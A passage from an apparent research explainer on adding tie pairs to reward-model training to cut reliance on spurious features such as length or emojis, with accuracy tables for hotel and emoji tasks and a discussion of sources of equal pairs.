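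They compare selecting ties by score gap with selecting them by influence, which estimates how much adding a particular tie would reduce reliance on spurious features. Influence is more precise in theory, but computing it requires gradients, an estimate of the loss's curvature and a separate set of ties to measure reliance, while the score gap requires only a forward pass.

If the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the strict data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

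$$|\Delta|\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{|\Delta|}{2}\right)$$

A tie with a gap of 2 is then worth about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. A wider gap produces a stronger gradient and makes it more likely that the responses differ in the features the model relies on. This holds only on average, and some ties increase reliance on spurious features. Those ties can be detected from their influence but not from their gap.

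The researchers tested the methods on Llama 3.2 1B with 5,000 strict pairs, a pool of 2,000 ties and three seeds. One task was a new version of the hotel test with a weaker correlation. In the other, the preferred response was always the safe one, and it usually contained more blue diamond emojis. Each tie in the emoji task paired a safe response with the same text without the diamonds.

The next table shows accuracy on test data with the correlation removed. The typical gap is the root mean square of the score gaps between responses that should score equally.

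| Ties added | Hotels: accuracy | Hotels: typical gap | Emojis: accuracy | Emojis: typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 5.2 | 71.1% | 4.5 |
| 500 at random | 85.7% | 2.3 | 77.5% | 2.3 |
| 500 with the widest gaps | 92.9% | 1.2 | 81.3% | 1.4 |
| 500 with the most influence | 93.1% | 1.1 | 79.5% | 1.8 |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 0.7 | 84.0% | 0.8 |

The advantage over random selection was larger when the correlation was reversed. On hotels, accuracy was 92.1% with the 500 ties that had the widest gaps, 74.6% with 500 random ties, and 30.5% with no ties. On emojis, it was 68.4% with the widest-gap ties and 59.3% with random ones. It took 300 widest-gap ties to beat 750 random ties on hotels, and 500 to beat 750 on emojis.

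In a small neural reward model, accuracy on reversed data was about 7.5 points higher with 500 selected ties than with random ones, and also higher than with 1,500 random ties. Selecting ties by score gap worked about as well there as selecting them by influence, and better on emojis. In a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, selected ties also did better than random ones, but selecting by influence worked somewhat better than selecting by score gap on hotels.

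Selection helps most at small and medium budgets, and less as the selected set approaches the full pool. Using all 2,000 ties gave the best results on both tasks. Since 2,000 ties add only 40% to a training set of 5,000 pairs, a developer could use them all. Selection would save more work if people had to check each tie before training, because they could check only the pairs with the widest gaps.

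Reducing a model's reliance on spurious features can lower its accuracy while the original correlation still holds. With the full pool, accuracy on the original emoji distribution fell from 96.1% to 92.6%, while hotel accuracy stayed near 98%. In the linear simulation, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2%. The causal features in the simulation were noisy measures of quality, so the spurious features helped predict the winner.

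With many ties, continuing to train the model already trained on strict pairs worked less well than starting again. Continued training on all 2,000 hotel ties raised accuracy with the correlation removed from 73.4% to 86.9%, but it also raised the typical score gap between equally good hotels from 5.2 to 5.7. Because accuracy can improve without the gap shrinking, developers who add ties to an existing model should measure both. With only 100 ties, however, continued training gave better accuracy on reversed data than starting again (67.3% versus 55.9%).

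### Where equal pairs come from

All these results assume a supply of equal pairs, and neither paper has a general way to produce them. If the developer knows the spurious feature, the easiest method is to change only that feature, as with the diamonds. If the developer suspects several features, a language model can rewrite a response to be longer, more formal or more heavily formatted. *Crome* (2025), a method for training reward models, applies a tie loss to neutral pairs written by a language model. A rewrite can change the content by accident, for example by dropping a caveat, so the developer needs to check each pair before labeling it a tie.

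Edited pairs mainly cover the features that the developer thought to change. Two independently written answers that experts judge equal will usually differ in many other features too, and training on such ties can reduce the weights on those features without anyone having to identify them. *SoliReward*'s ties between passing videos have this kind of variety, which may be part of why they limit isolated high scores. But independently written pairs need a judge to decide that they are equal, which isn't necessary when the only edit is removing a few emojis, so a mixture of both kinds seems sensible.

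RRM, another 2025 method for reward models, avoids both editing and judging. As Moya and colleagues describe it, RRM takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. Neither response answers the current prompt, but one may be clearer or more accurate. Training on such a tie therefore also changes the weights on causal features, and the theory of tie training doesn't cover this case.

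A developer who can find nearly equal pairs might ask annotators to look harder and pick the slightly better response instead of marking a tie. These labels also teach the model something about quality, but the benefit shrinks as the difference does, and irrelevant features are most likely to sway annotators when the decision is close. If annotators pick the longer response in 60 of 100 nearly equal pairs, the new labels add an average bias toward length, which balanced labels would not.

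Another option is to collect strict pairs in which the better response is the shorter one. Each pair reduces the length weight more than a tie does and also teaches the model about quality. But the developer has to know that length is the problem, and too many of these pairs would make the length weight negative. In the two-feature example, exact ties with balanced labels can only move the length weight toward zero.
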